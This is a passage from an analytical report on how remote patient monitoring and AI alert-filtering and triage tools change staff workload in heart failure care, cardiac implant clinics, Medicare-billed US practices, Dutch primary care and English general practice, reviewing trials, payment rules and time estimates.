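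The patients also differed. All 34 monitored patients had been in hospital in the month before they joined, compared with 56% of the usual-care patients at Máxima and 39% at Catharina. Such patients need more care anyway, so the comparison exaggerates the work that monitoring creates. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 83 patients who had recently been in hospital, monitored patients now had significantly fewer in-person appointments with cardiologists than patients at Catharina. The researchers do not mention any change in the result for nurses, which suggests that the extra nursing work remained.

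The study probably understates the work in other ways too. Staff offered monitoring to patients who seemed able to cope with the technology, and these patients are likely to need less help. The study used a standard duration for each type of consultation, so it probably leaves out time nurses spent looking through normal readings without calling anyone. But the standard durations could be too long for a brief call about a single alert, which would overstate the work. With only 34 monitored patients, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in readmissions or in cardiologists' time.

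Máxima has since moved the introductory session into the hospital. Both hospitals now also use e-nurses, who need less specialist training. They monitor patients with several different diseases and are the first to deal with alerts. In a pilot, Máxima's e-nurses also monitor Catharina's stable patients. This shifts work from scarce specialists to staff who are easier to find, although total hours may not fall.

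Seven other Dutch hospital sites have gone further, each setting up a new department for the task, according to *Structuring telemonitoring in heart failure care in The Netherlands*. Technical support staff help patients install the app, monitoring nurses follow the readings, and heart failure nurse specialists and cardiologists handle harder decisions. Patients stay in the programme as long as they take part and benefit, so the number each department monitors will grow every year unless as many leave as join.

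### A randomised test in Finland

An older Finnish trial helps show whether the Dutch nurses had more work only because their patients were sicker. In *Use of Home Telemonitoring to Support Multidisciplinary Care of Heart Failure Patients*, Vuorinen, Leppänen and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 94 patients at Helsinki University Central Hospital to remote monitoring or usual care for about six months. Monitored patients sent their weight, blood pressure, pulse and symptoms once a week through a mobile phone app, which compared the readings with targets the nurse set.

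Monitored patients spent 136 minutes with the nurse, compared with 87 for control patients. Doctors' time was similar for the two groups, at 76 and 69 minutes. Patients were randomly assigned to monitoring, so differences in illness are unlikely to explain the nurse's extra 49 minutes. The nurse spent 10 to 20 of those minutes teaching patients to use the equipment. The 49 minutes include only time at the clinic, not phone calls, of which there were about five per monitored patient and one per control patient.

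The nurse phoned patients most often to remind them to send their readings. Patients phoned to ask what their readings meant or to change the dose of their diuretics, medicines that remove fluid. They also made more unplanned visits to the clinic, usually because they were worried about getting worse, with an average of 3.7 against 1.0 in the control group. Measuring themselves seems to have made patients more attentive to their illness, and their questions went to the nurse.

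Monitored patients spent an average of 0.7 days in hospital for heart failure and the others 1.4, but so few patients were admitted that the difference could be due to chance. Staff adjusted monitored patients' medicines more often, which might benefit them over a longer period. The nurse welcomed the extra contact. The patients were fairly young, at 58 on average, and lived close to a well-staffed clinic, so they may have had less to gain from monitoring than most people with heart failure. The Finnish result suggests that the sicker patients in the Dutch study explain only part of the increase in nursing work there.

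### The staff behind the successful trials

Some trials have found that remote monitoring reduces deaths and hospital readmissions among heart failure patients. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues cite two pooled analyses in which it reduced first readmissions for heart failure by 22%. *Digital Health Strategies in Heart Failure*, a 2026 analysis of 16 randomised trials with 8,618 patients, found an 18% reduction in deaths. But the benefit depended on the type of service. Deaths fell by 21% in trials of structured remote management, and by 29% where doctors adjusted treatment using pressure readings from inside the heart and its vessels. In trials that only collected readings from devices such as scales and blood pressure cuffs, deaths fell by 7%, which could be due to chance. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a 2025 review of 32 trials, found that most showed no effect on deaths. Only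 6 of the 19 trials that counted heart failure readmissions found a reduction.

The German trial TIM-HF2 shows how much staffing a successful service can involve. Its 1,538 patients had all been in hospital for heart failure within the previous year. The monitored group sent in their weight, blood pressure, oxygen level, a heart tracing and a rating of their own health every day. Doctors and nurses at a centre in Berlin were available around the clock to review the data, and patients had a monthly phone interview. *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure* (Spethmann, Hindricks and colleagues, 2024) reports that, over a year, the monitored group lost 17.8 days per patient to death or unplanned hospital stays for heart and circulatory problems, compared with 24.2 days in the usual-care group. There were 7.9 deaths per 100 patient-years with monitoring and 11.3 without.

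The service cost €1,414 per patient per year, of which 78%, or about €1,100, paid for the centre's staff, according to Sydow, Prescher and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-effectiveness of noninvasive telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure*. If an hour of staff time cost €50 on average, that would buy 22 hours a year for each patient, about five times the consultation time of a monitored patient in the Dutch study. Much of that time would go to keeping people on duty at night. The service still saved the German health insurers a net €1,758 per patient per year, because monitored patients needed less other care. Nobody measured how many staff hours hospitals and other providers saved. A health system might save money and still be unable to find the nurses and cardiologists for the centre.

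Germany's public health insurance has since adopted remote monitoring for some high-risk patients, but with less demanding staffing rules than the trial had. A centre must review readings on at least five days a week, or daily for the most severely ill, and process alerts within 24 hours. It is uncertain whether a service run to these minimum standards would save as many lives as one with doctors and nurses available day and night.

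In OptiLink-HF, another German trial, doctors were meant to receive an alert when an implanted device detected fluid building up in a patient's chest. Technical faults stopped 24% of the alerts from reaching them. Spethmann and colleagues also report that in 40% of cases the response was inadequate because nobody contacted the patient, the contact came too late, or the treatment was not appropriate. Patients in the monitored group did no better than the others.

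Machine learning might reduce the number of staff a remote follow-up centre needs by selecting which patients they review each day. Hinrichs, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence based real-time prediction of imminent heart failure hospitalisation*, trained a model on the TIM-HF2 data and tested it on 195 patients whose data were not used in training. In a simulation, reviewing only the third of patients with the highest risk scores each day would have caught 95% of the heart failure admissions in the following week.

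That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers counted an admission as caught if the patient was in the top third on at least one of the seven days before it. Picking a third of the patients at random each day would include any given patient at least once in seven days about 94% of the time. The results for the top 10% are better evidence. Reviewing that group would have caught 81% of admissions with the model, about 71% with the fixed rules used in the trial and about 52% with random choice. The model therefore seems to rank patients usefully, but the researchers have not yet tested whether it's safe to leave the other patients unreviewed.

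### Checking pacemakers and other implants from a distance

Remote checks of devices implanted in the chest have a longer history. A pacemaker corrects a slow heartbeat, and a defibrillator gives a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Cardiac resynchronisation devices make the two sides of the heart beat together. A loop recorder, also called an insertable cardiac monitor, only records the rhythm, often to find out why someone has fainted.

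Patients with these implants used to visit a clinic several times a year so that staff could read the device and test its battery. Modern implants can send the same information from home, on a schedule and when they detect something unusual. In Australia, the share of implants that came with remote monitoring equipment rose from 60% in 2019 to 85% in 2023. A remote check can make a clinic visit unnecessary, but someone still has to open, interpret and record the transmission, and perhaps act on it.

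In *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*, Seiler, Biundo and colleagues (2021) timed remote checks and clinic visits. Observers with stopwatches spent a week in each of 11 American and European clinics, but the researchers excluded one clinic's remote checks because there was too little data. A remote check took 9 to 14 minutes of staff time, and a clinic visit took 38 to 51 minutes. The researchers then multiplied these times by the number of checks and visits a patient could expect in a year.

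| Device | Transmissions per patient per year | Hours on remote checks | Hours on clinic visits | Total hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 3.6–3.7 | 0.6–0.8 | 1.0–1.3 | 1.6–2.1 |
| Defibrillator | 4.6–5.1 | 1.0 | 1.1–1.4 | 2.0–2.4 |
| Resynchronisation device | 5.1–5.9 | 1.2 | 1.1–1.2 | 2.4 |
| Loop recorder | 35.6–38.9 | 6.7–8.4 | 1.0 | 7.7–9.3 |

The ends of each range are the American and European averages. Patient calls, connection problems and similar tasks took about another 17 minutes per patient per year in the American clinics. The researchers observed how long each task took, but the yearly totals also depend on assumptions about how often patients transmit data and attend the clinic. Several of the researchers worked for Medtronic, which makes these implants, or for the consultancy Deloitte.

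On these figures, a year of remote checks on an American pacemaker patient takes about as long as one clinic visit, so monitoring these patients saves staff time only if it removes more than one visit a year. For a patient with a loop recorder, a year of remote checks takes as long as 11 visits.

Clinics do not appear to drop that many visits. *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Sheahen, O’hagan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 clinics in Australia and New Zealand. Patients with remote monitoring had a scheduled visit every 10.0 months on average, compared with every 7.2 months for those without it. That is roughly half a visit fewer each year, or a little over 20 minutes at the stopwatch study's times, while the remote checks on a pacemaker take 36 to 50 minutes.

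Under international guidance published in 2023, a visit every 24 months is reasonable for pacemaker and defibrillator patients whose devices are connected and trouble-free. *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Allred, Seiler and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 90% of 471 clinic staff, mostly American, still scheduled visits once or twice a year. The survey ran within months of the guidance, so clinics had had little time to change. Payment rules also matter. Most American clinics scheduled remote checks every three months for pacemakers and every month for loop recorders, which matches how often insurers will pay for them. A clinic that earned money from both checks and visits would have little financial reason to cut either.

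Dropping routine clinic visits saved clinicians no time in a randomised Australian trial of remote monitoring. Fitzgerald, May and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders*, assigned 100 patients either to remote monitoring with no scheduled visits or to clinic visits at six weeks, six months and a year. Clinicians spent 33 minutes per patient with remote monitoring and 29 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not count administration such as booking appointments and sending letters. Including it might have favoured remote monitoring.

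Patients saved far more time, spending 23 minutes on follow-up with remote monitoring against 260 for those who attended the clinic. With remote monitoring, doctors diagnosed events on the same day instead of after about 40 days. Work also moved between staff, because a technician first checked the patients who came to the clinic, but a doctor reviewed the initial remote alerts. The researchers note that a doctor who handles every transmission will spend more time than on clinic visits, while the technician spends less. If the technician passes on only the worrying transmissions, the doctor's time stays about the same.

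Estimates of the time spent on loop recorders range from half an hour a year in the Australian trial to more than eight hours in the stopwatch study. One reason is the number of transmissions. The typical Australian patient sent five or six in a year, though one sent 1,941, whereas the stopwatch study assumed more than 35. The other reason is that researchers count different things. In a 2024 study, *Implantable cardiac monitors*, reviewers took an average of 34 seconds to inspect one heart recording, which came to 83 minutes per patient per year. A full check also includes opening the manufacturer's website, writing in the patient's record and arranging follow-up, and each transmission may contain several recordings.

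### How many staff the clinics need

The Australian and New Zealand clinics estimated that remote monitoring takes up 30% of their workload, but their answers varied widely and none of the clinics timed the work. Cardiac physiologists, specialists in testing the heart and its devices, review the alerts at about 90% of the clinics. The clinics' hours leave out work done by device manufacturers. Industry sources told Sheahen and colleagues that manufacturers support more than 40% of remotely monitored patients in Australia, but the clinics reported a much smaller role for the companies.

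The Heart Rhythm Society, a US-based professional body, issued the 2023 guidance with its counterparts in Europe, Asia-Pacific and Latin America. It recommends at least 3.0 full-time equivalent staff, including clinical and administrative staff, per 1,000 remotely monitored patients (Varma, 2023, *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement*). It also says that manufacturers should not take a direct part in clinical care, though they do in many Australian clinics.

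Many of the recommendations rest on expert opinion instead of formal studies. Seiler and colleagues count one full-time post as roughly 1,885 hours a year, so the recommended three posts would provide about 5.7 hours per patient. That is several times what they measured with a stopwatch for remote checks on a pacemaker or defibrillator, but less than a loop recorder needs. Paid hours also have to cover holidays, training and quiet periods, so the surplus for pacemakers and defibrillators is smaller than it looks. A clinic with many loop recorders could still find three posts too few. In the survey by Allred and colleagues, 42% of staff said their clinic had too few people.

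Clinics can reduce the work by changing device settings. Many alerts repeat something staff already know, such as an irregular rhythm in a patient who has it permanently. When researchers switched on only a core set of important defibrillator alerts, each patient generated about one alert a year, according to Varma. Changing the settings takes some staff time for each patient but requires no machine learning.

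### AI that filters false alerts

A loop recorder lies under the skin, outside the heart, and can misclassify muscle movement or a weak signal as an abnormal rhythm. Several manufacturers now use machine learning to check the recordings before staff see them. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI, a neural network trained on more than a million heart recordings, hides episodes that it classifies as false. Biotronik's SmartECG labels doubtful episodes but leaves them on the screen. As of April 2026, such software was commercially available only for loop recorders, according to *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*.

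In tests on recordings that experts had already classified, AccuRhythm removed 88% of false alerts for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, and 97% of those for pauses in the heartbeat, while keeping at least 99% of the real alerts. The effect in clinics is smaller. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,109 American patients whose recorders had the software with 13,211 whose recorders did not. Patients with the software averaged 3.5 alerts a year that needed no action, against 8.7 for the others, a reduction of 58.5%. The reduction was about 50% when the comparison included only other Medtronic recorders.

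The researchers calculate that a clinic with 600 such patients would save 559 staff hours a year, or about 0.3 of a full-time post. They multiplied the number of missing alerts by 11.3 minutes, the time Seiler and colleagues had found for a check with no action, and did not time anyone themselves. In the clinics they studied, much of the saving would not have gone to the clinic, because technicians at Octagos Health, an outside monitoring company, had dismissed the alerts in question without passing them on. Some of the researchers work for Medtronic, and others own shares in Octagos.

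Scotland's health service turned on AccuRhythm, an alert-filtering software, for all its eligible patients in May 2025. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compares alerts at four hospitals before and after the change. The number that staff had to review for 445 patients fell from 4,261 to 2,509, or 41%. The software removed only 1,007 alerts, 29% of those that would otherwise have reached staff, so something else must account for the rest of the fall. The paper reports 12 months of data on each side, but it came out in April 2026, less than 11 months after the software went live. Unless the start date is wrong, the second period was shorter, and fewer alerts would be expected for that reason alone.

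Alexander and colleagues estimate that the software saved physiologists 185 to 218 hours a year, or about four hours a week. This assumes that each hidden alert would have taken 11 to 13 minutes, the time per transmission in the stopwatch study. If each had taken only the 34 seconds needed to inspect one recording, the saving would be under ten hours a year. The true saving is probably in between, because staff also have to open and document alerts but can dismiss many false ones quickly.

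In the Scottish study, 7% of patients generated more than 90% of the alerts. Finding out why these 30 or so recorders misfire and changing their settings might save as much time as the software. The researchers did not check what happened to patients whose alerts the software hid.

Filters for pacemakers and defibrillators are at an earlier stage. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* presents a model that could cut the review of suspected irregular rhythms from these devices by 92% in one hospital's test data without missing any real irregular rhythms. It would have little effect on staffing in clinics where most of the devices are pacemakers, since all the remote checks on a pacemaker patient take less than an hour a year.

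## Remote monitoring in American and Dutch primary care

Family doctors and their nurses look after most people with high blood pressure, and remote monitoring in primary care usually tracks these patients' blood pressure or weight. These patients are less ill than those at heart failure clinics, where monitoring added to nurses' work, but a practice has far more of them. Neither the American payment rules nor the Dutch CVRM-Box scheme depends on machine learning, although American practices can use it.

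### What Medicare pays for

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Its guidance for clinicians, *Telehealth & Remote Monitoring* (2025), divides remote monitoring into three parts, which practices bill separately. First, staff teach the patient to use the device and set it up. Second, the practice supplies the device, which must send readings automatically. Third, someone reviews the readings and manages the patient's treatment. The conditions for billing two of these parts changed in January 2026.

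| Part of the service | Minimum for payment until the end of 2025 | Minimum since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and set-up | Paid once per patient | No change |
| Device supply | Readings on 16 days out of 30 | Readings on 2 days out of 30 |
| Treatment management | 20 minutes of staff time in a month | 10 minutes of staff time in a month |

Medicare's old minimums did not suit patients who needed only 10 to 14 days of monitoring after leaving hospital, or a brief check-in each month, according to UTHealth Houston's *Remote Patient Monitoring (RPM)*. In 2026 Medicare pays a national average of $21.71 for set-up and $52.11 a month for the device, according to Health Recovery Solutions, which sells monitoring services. The device payment is the same whether a patient sends readings on two days or thirty. It comes to about $625 per patient over a year, and the practice has to pay for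 the equipment out of that.

Only one clinician can bill for monitoring a given patient in any 30-day period. CMS lets other staff do the work under "general supervision", meaning the clinician directs them but need not be present.

The change to the device rule may spare staff some work. Until 2026 a practice was paid nothing for the device if the patient sent readings on fewer than 16 days, so it had good reason to telephone patients who forgot, as the nurse in the Finnish heart failure trial often did. Now it can get the full amount even if the patient falls short of 16 days.

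### Why practices have little reason to save minutes

Medicare pays for treatment management in steps, based on the minutes spent. Suppose a nurse spends 22 minutes a month on each of 100 monitored patients, about 37 hours in all. The practice buys software that sorts the readings and cuts her time to 12 minutes each, freeing nearly 17 hours a month. Under the old rules, the practice would have lost the management payment for all 100 patients. Under the new ones, it gets the smaller payment for ten minutes. If the software cuts her time to eight minutes, the practice gets nothing for managing treatment. A practice whose nurse spends 35 minutes per patient has a reason to cut her time to 20, but not much further.

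The device payment has the opposite effect because it does not depend on staff time. A practice can collect it even if nobody spends ten minutes on the patient's readings. This rewards practices for enrolling more patients and spending little time on each, whether good software makes that possible or nobody checks the readings.

In July 2026 CMS asked for comments on an idea that would remove this difference. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, an American law firm, CMS would replace its 17 remote monitoring billing codes with four, each requiring a device, transmitted data and at least 20 minutes of treatment management that includes live contact with the patient. At 20 minutes a month, 1,000 patients monitored all year would take 4,000 staff hours, or just over two full-time posts. If better software cut the time below the minimum, the practice would lose the whole payment, including the part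 for the device.

Faster work could also lower payment rates. CMS has long used surveys to estimate how long services take. In *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025), it announced that it may in future prefer studies that measure time, and that it would use hospital outpatient data to set some remote monitoring rates for 2026. If such studies timed practices that had become faster, CMS would have grounds to pay all practices less.

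Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, has complained that paying a fee for each service "rewarded volume over value". He was talking about Medicare in general, but the description fits remote monitoring well.

### More patients at practices that adopted monitoring

*Practices That Adopted Remote Physiologic Monitoring Increased Medicare Revenue and Outpatient Visits*, published in Health Affairs in November 2025 by Mitchell Tang of Columbia University and three colleagues, examined what happened to practices that began billing Medicare for remote monitoring. The study used Medicare claims, the bills that practices send to the government, from 2017 to 2023. It identified 754 primary care practices that had begun billing for monitoring by 2021 and matched 740 of them to 2,215 similar practices that had not, according to AJMC's *Remote Physiological Monitoring Improves Patient Access, Care, and Revenue*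 (2025).

Over the next two years, the adopters' Medicare revenue rose by 20% relative to the matched practices. According to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Remote Patient Monitoring Boosts Primary Care Revenue and Care Capacity*, about a quarter of the increase came from extra visits and care management, such as coordinating treatment for people with several long-term illnesses. The rest came from billing for monitoring. The Commonwealth Fund, an American foundation that pays for health policy research, supported the study.

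The researchers had expected practices to favour monitored patients at the expense of others. To test this, they scored 877,708 patients on how likely they were to be monitored, based on characteristics such as their illnesses. Visits by the patients most likely to be monitored rose by 3.8%, and the researchers found no loss of access among the others. Practices that adopted monitoring also saw 2.9% more patients each quarter and provided 4.3% more outpatient visits. Most of the extra visits were by telephone or video.

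This looks like stretching, because a practice takes on a new service and sees more people without its other patients losing out. One would also expect this where demand grows with capacity, since many Americans live in areas short of primary care.

Adopting practices also had 2.7% more clinicians billing Medicare, according to TechTarget's *Adopting RPM linked to 20% hike in Medicare revenue*. Dividing the growth in patients, visits and revenue by the growth in clinicians gives increases per clinician of only about 0.2% in patients and 1.6% in visits, but about 17% in revenue. Each of these estimates has a margin of error, and a count of clinicians does not measure the hours they work. Still, these figures suggest that the adopters mostly got bigger, and that their clinicians did not see many more patients each.

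Even that comparison leaves out most of the people who might be doing the monitoring. A claim identifies the patient, the service and the billing clinician. Nurses and assistants who work under that clinician's supervision do not bill, so a claim for 20 minutes of treatment management looks the same whether the practice's longstanding nurse, a new assistant or a contractor did the work.

A hypothetical practice has staff who work 10,000 hours a year for 5,000 patients, or two hours per patient. After it starts monitoring, its patient list grows by 2.9%, to 5,145. If it hires nobody, staff hours fall to 1.94 per patient, and the practice has stretched its staff. If it hires a half-time assistant for 940 hours a year, staff hours rise to 2.13 per patient, and monitoring has added work. If a contractor supplies the 940 hours instead, the practice's payroll records still give 1.94, but the true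 figure is 2.13. The practice could submit identical Medicare claims in all three cases.

Tang and colleagues suggest that practices may have added medical assistants and nurses, or used outside companies, to bill more per clinician, and they call for research on this. There is some sign of the extra work at Intermountain Health, a Utah hospital group, where nurses review patients' blood pressure readings before discussing treatment with doctors, the kidney specialist Anitha Vijayan told AJMC. Vijayan also estimated that starting a monitoring scheme costs $20,000 or more, roughly what Medicare pays in a year for 32 patients' devices.

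The finding on access also has limits, since claims record visits but not how long patients waited for them or how rushed they were. The researchers had claims only from traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly. Practices could have made room for more of these patients by seeing fewer people with private insurance, and the data would not show it. Matching also does not rule out that practices already planning to expand were more likely to take up monitoring. Adopters were more likely than other practices to offer care management already and to belong to groups of providers that share responsibility for the cost of their patients' care.

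### The cost to Medicare, and who may do the work

If revenue rose by 20% at every primary care practice, Medicare would spend about $6 billion more a year, according to TechTarget. The estimate assumes that every practice would respond as the early adopters did, which is doubtful because the first to adopt were probably the practices that expected to gain the most. Tang and colleagues still warn that unchecked adoption could raise spending substantially. They recommend evidence-based limits on how long practices can monitor a patient and on which patients qualify.

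Traditional Medicare payments for remote monitoring rose from $6.8 million in 2019 to $194.5 million in 2023, and the number of patients using it rose from 44,500 to 451,000, according to figures from the Peterson Center on Healthcare that TechTarget reports. Payments per patient therefore almost tripled, from about $150 to about $430 a year, so practices were billing for more months or more services per patient as well as for more patients.

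The Office of Inspector General at the US health department, which audits Medicare, has published two reports raising concerns about the growth of remote monitoring, its weak oversight and whether practices use it appropriately, according to McDermott+'s *CMS proposes sweeping remote monitoring changes following OIG scrutiny*. CMS responded in July 2026 by proposing tighter rules. One would require a clinician to hold a visit before monitoring starts, to judge whether it suits the patient and obtain consent.

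CMS's proposal with the largest effect on staffing was to pay for monitoring only when clinical staff employed by the practice, not a contractor, did the work. CMS cited the inspectors' findings and the need to curb fraud and waste, as Barnes & Thornburg's *CMS Proposes to Restrict Outsourced Remote Monitoring Services Under Medicare* (2026) explains. The rule was to start in January 2027, but CMS postponed it to 1 January 2029 after an outcry from the virtual care industry, according to Vaidya's *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (2026).

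The rule would affect small practices most. A practice with 50 monitored patients who each need 20 minutes a month has 200 hours of monitoring work a year, about a tenth of a full-time post. A contractor can combine the work of many such practices to fill its nurses' time. Without a contractor, the practice would have to give the work to its existing staff or stop monitoring. Large practices could hire nurses, perhaps from the contractors, and those nurses would then do the same work for a different employer. The rule would at least make Medicare's claims more informative, because a payment for monitoring would mean that the practice's own staff had done it.

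### Fewer nurse visits in a Dutch model

Dutch practices lose less income than American ones when patients visit less often, because much of their income is a fixed sum for each registered patient. *A Cardiovascular Care Pathway Supported by Remote Patient Management* (Heijdra Suasnabar, Rakers and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mainly from Leiden University Medical Center, estimates how a monitoring scheme called CVRM-Box would affect work in a typical practice.

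The scheme is for people who have had a heart attack or stroke, or who have a high risk of heart disease or stroke. Each patient gets a blood pressure monitor, scales, an activity tracker and an app, and measures blood pressure and weight once a week. A practice nurse reviews the readings at least weekly on a dashboard inside the patient record, where automated alerts flag abnormal values. Patients are also told to contact the nurse if, for example, their upper blood pressure reading goes above 180, or above 140 three times in a row. A student working as the doctor's assistant introduces the equipment, runs a help desk and phones patients who have sent nothing for three weeks.

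| Work per year, per full-time nurse or doctor | Usual care | With monitoring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse, long visits | 147.2 hours | 157.7 hours | +10.5 hours |
| Nurse, short visits | 131.1 hours | 94.7 hours | −36.4 hours |
| Nurse, all visits | 278.3 hours | 252.4 hours | −25.9 hours |
| Nurse, remote consultations | 211.7 | 167.0 | −44.7 |
| Doctor, all visits | 7.9 hours | 7.4 hours | −0.5 hours |
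| Doctor, remote consultations | 10.2 | 6.9 | −3.3 |

The researchers observed how often patients had short visits, long visits and remote consultations, but nobody timed these hours. The data came from a 12-month study at six practices, which compared patients in the scheme with similar patients in usual care. Monitored patients had 18% fewer consultations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Their blood pressure, measured at the practice, was slightly lower, though not by a statistically significant amount, so there is no sign that seeing the nurse less often harmed them.

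The rest of the calculation uses standard figures and assumptions. A short visit to the nurse counts as 15 minutes and a long one as 30, while the doctor's visits count as 10 and 20. The typical practice has one doctor, 0.83 of a nurse and 2,100 patients, according to a 2012 report. Of these patients, 420 have heart disease or a high risk of it. The researchers assumed that 55% of them, or 231 people, would be eligible, and their formula treats all 231 as taking part. If half of them declined, the saving would be about half as large.

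The result for doctors follows almost directly from another assumption the researchers made, that nurses handle 95% of the visits and doctors 5%. The published hours fit that split both with and without monitoring. Doctors in this model have fewer than eight hours of such visits a year, so no monitoring scheme could save them much. Heijdra Suasnabar and colleagues do not treat the half hour as a real saving, since learning to use the scheme would take about as long.

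The saving of 25.9 hours a year is for a full-time nurse, but the typical practice has only 0.83 of one, so it saves about 21.5 hours of nurse time a year. This is 25 minutes a week, or less than six minutes a year for each patient.

The formula counts visits but not the nurse's weekly review of the dashboard. Spending a little over six seconds a week on each of the 231 patients would use up the entire saving. Counting the avoided remote consultations at ten minutes apiece would raise the saving from 25 minutes a week to about 32. That might be enough time to open only the records that the alerts flag, but not to look at everyone's readings. The Dutch model therefore can't show whether the scheme saves nursing time overall, and a study timing the weekly review would be an inexpensive way to find out.

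Some of the work also moves to the students, whose hours the workload estimate omits. The researchers put the initial staff cost at €26 per patient. Even at €52 an hour, a high rate for a student, that pays for half an hour per patient, or about 115 hours for the practice. This is more than five years of the nurse's time savings, before counting the help desk and the reminder calls. A practice that can recruit students but not nurses might still welcome the change.

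A regional health insurer and local care providers financed the scheme through a long-term agreement to share any savings from greater efficiency. Several of the researchers also ran the six-practice study. They call the workload estimate exploratory and warn that it may not hold in countries where doctors do more of this work or where practices earn a fee for every visit.

In the American study, visits rose by 4.3% after practices adopted monitoring, while in the Dutch one consultations fell by 18%. The way practices are paid could explain this, because an American practice earns more from each extra visit and a Dutch one mostly does not. But the American researchers counted visits across whole practices, while the Dutch researchers counted consultations only for monitored patients and the patients matched to them, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

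Over a patient's lifetime, the scheme would cost €924 more than usual care, and a national rollout would add about €662 million to Dutch health spending over five years. That is roughly €700 for each hour of nursing time saved nationwide. The scheme would also improve patients' health, and the researchers judge it good value for patients with uncontrolled blood pressure or a previous heart attack or stroke, but poor value for the 48% who have none of these. A practice that left this last group out would monitor only about half of the 231 patients, and its nurse would save fewer than the 21.5 hours.

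## AI triage of patient requests in English general practice

General practitioners (GPs), or family doctors, in England spend part of each day deciding which patients need care first and who should provide it. AI triage software can do some or all of this sorting. English practices had earlier tried sorting requests by telephone, and a large randomised trial measured how this affected staff.

### Telephone triage in the ESTEEM trial

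The ESTEEM trial tested whether a clinician's phone call could reduce the work created by patients asking to be seen the same day. The Lancet published the main results in 2014, and *The clinical effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of telephone triage* (Campbell, Fletcher and colleagues, 2015) gives the full account. The trial randomly assigned 42 practices in four parts of England to have a GP phone each patient back, have a nurse do so, or carry on as before. The nurses used software that prompted them with questions and suggested how urgent the problem was.

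The trial included 20,990 patients, and the researchers could count contacts within 28 days for 16,211 of them. A contact meant any consultation with the practice, an out-of-hours service, a walk-in centre or an emergency department, including the triage call.

| | Usual care | GP phones first | Nurse phones first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts per patient over 28 days | 1.91 | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Estimated change in all contacts | | +33% | +48% |
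| Change in GP contacts, phone and face to face | | +38% | −16% |
| Change in face-to-face GP contacts | | −39% | −20% |
| Clinician minutes per patient on the first day | 9.6 | 10.3 | 14.8 |
| Cost per patient over 28 days | about £75 | about £75 | about £75 |

GP triage mostly moved doctors' work from the consulting room to the telephone. Nurse triage shifted work from doctors to nurses and took about five minutes more of clinicians' time per patient. An average practice of 7,000 patients gets about 20 same-day requests a day, so this would add about an hour and three-quarters of work daily. Costs stayed level because phone calls and nurses' time are cheaper than face-to-face GP appointments. Patients' health was similar in all groups, but they liked nurse triage slightly less.

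Most of the extra contacts were the triage calls themselves. Assuming one triage call per patient, patients phoned by a GP had about 1.65 other contacts, against 1.91 in usual care. GPs therefore made about four calls for each later contact avoided, and nurses made about ten. This is the best argument for automating triage, since software could sort requests without using a clinician's time. But a doctor can also resolve the problem during the call, which software that only sorts requests can't do.

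In interviews, staff described how the work built up. One nurse had a list of 26 patients to ring before her clinic started. Some nurses spent 10 to 15 minutes on each patient because the software made them ask irrelevant questions, such as whether a woman in her eighties might be pregnant. The software had been designed for out-of-hours care and did not cover moles. Some doctors ignored the nurses' summaries and took the patient's history again. Practices ran the new system for only two or three months, so staff might have become quicker with more time.

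A later study, *Evaluation of telephone first approach to demand management in English general practice* (2017), reached a similar conclusion about workload in practices where a doctor phoned nearly every patient before booking. *The Use of Triage in Primary Care in the UK*, a 2025 review, likewise found that telephone triage by GPs or nurses did not reduce clinicians' total contact time.

### How a request moves through a practice

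Online forms have since replaced the telephone for many patient requests. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) reports that patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Many practices now use "total triage", assessing every request before booking an appointment.

*Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice with about 16,000 patients, which it calls Metro Group. A patient who has had a painful knee for three weeks, for example, fills in an online form, or a receptionist fills it in for her. The form goes to a senior doctor, who decides whether she needs an appointment, a phone call or a text message, and with whom. This triage doctor could receive more than 300 requests in a day. At two minutes each, 300 requests would take ten hours. Even with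 a second triage doctor on Mondays and another on call, the doctors struggled to keep up.

The researchers spent about 600 hours observing Metro Group and two other practices, and saw much work that would not appear in an appointment count. At one practice, a receptionist filtered requests and made sure they were in the right digital form before the doctor saw them. Doctors at Metro Group discussed difficult cases in the kitchens until the practice set up a dedicated triage room. The third practice had dropped telephone-based total triage and trained its receptionists to direct patients instead.

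Some triage software is rule-based, which means it follows questions and thresholds that clinicians wrote in advance, for example by sending an ambulance to anyone with crushing chest pain. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) explains that the NHS 111 urgent advice service works this way. Other software uses machine learning, which finds patterns in past requests. PATCHS, an online request system, has a machine learning add-on that flags urgent cases from what patients write. A language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text, could also converse with the patient or summarise the conversation for the doctor.

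Product names and advertising seldom make clear whether a triage tool uses machine learning, fixed rules or both. Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health, is widely described as AI-powered, but Suwar (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-Enhanced Triage in Primary Care*, classed it and a rival, Visiba, as rule-based with no machine learning. By January 2026, Rapid Health (2026) described AI-enabled components that work within rules set by clinicians. The *Service Definition* (2026) for GP Triage, from another supplier, describes an "AI engine" that asks follow-up questions, but that engine could use any of these methods.

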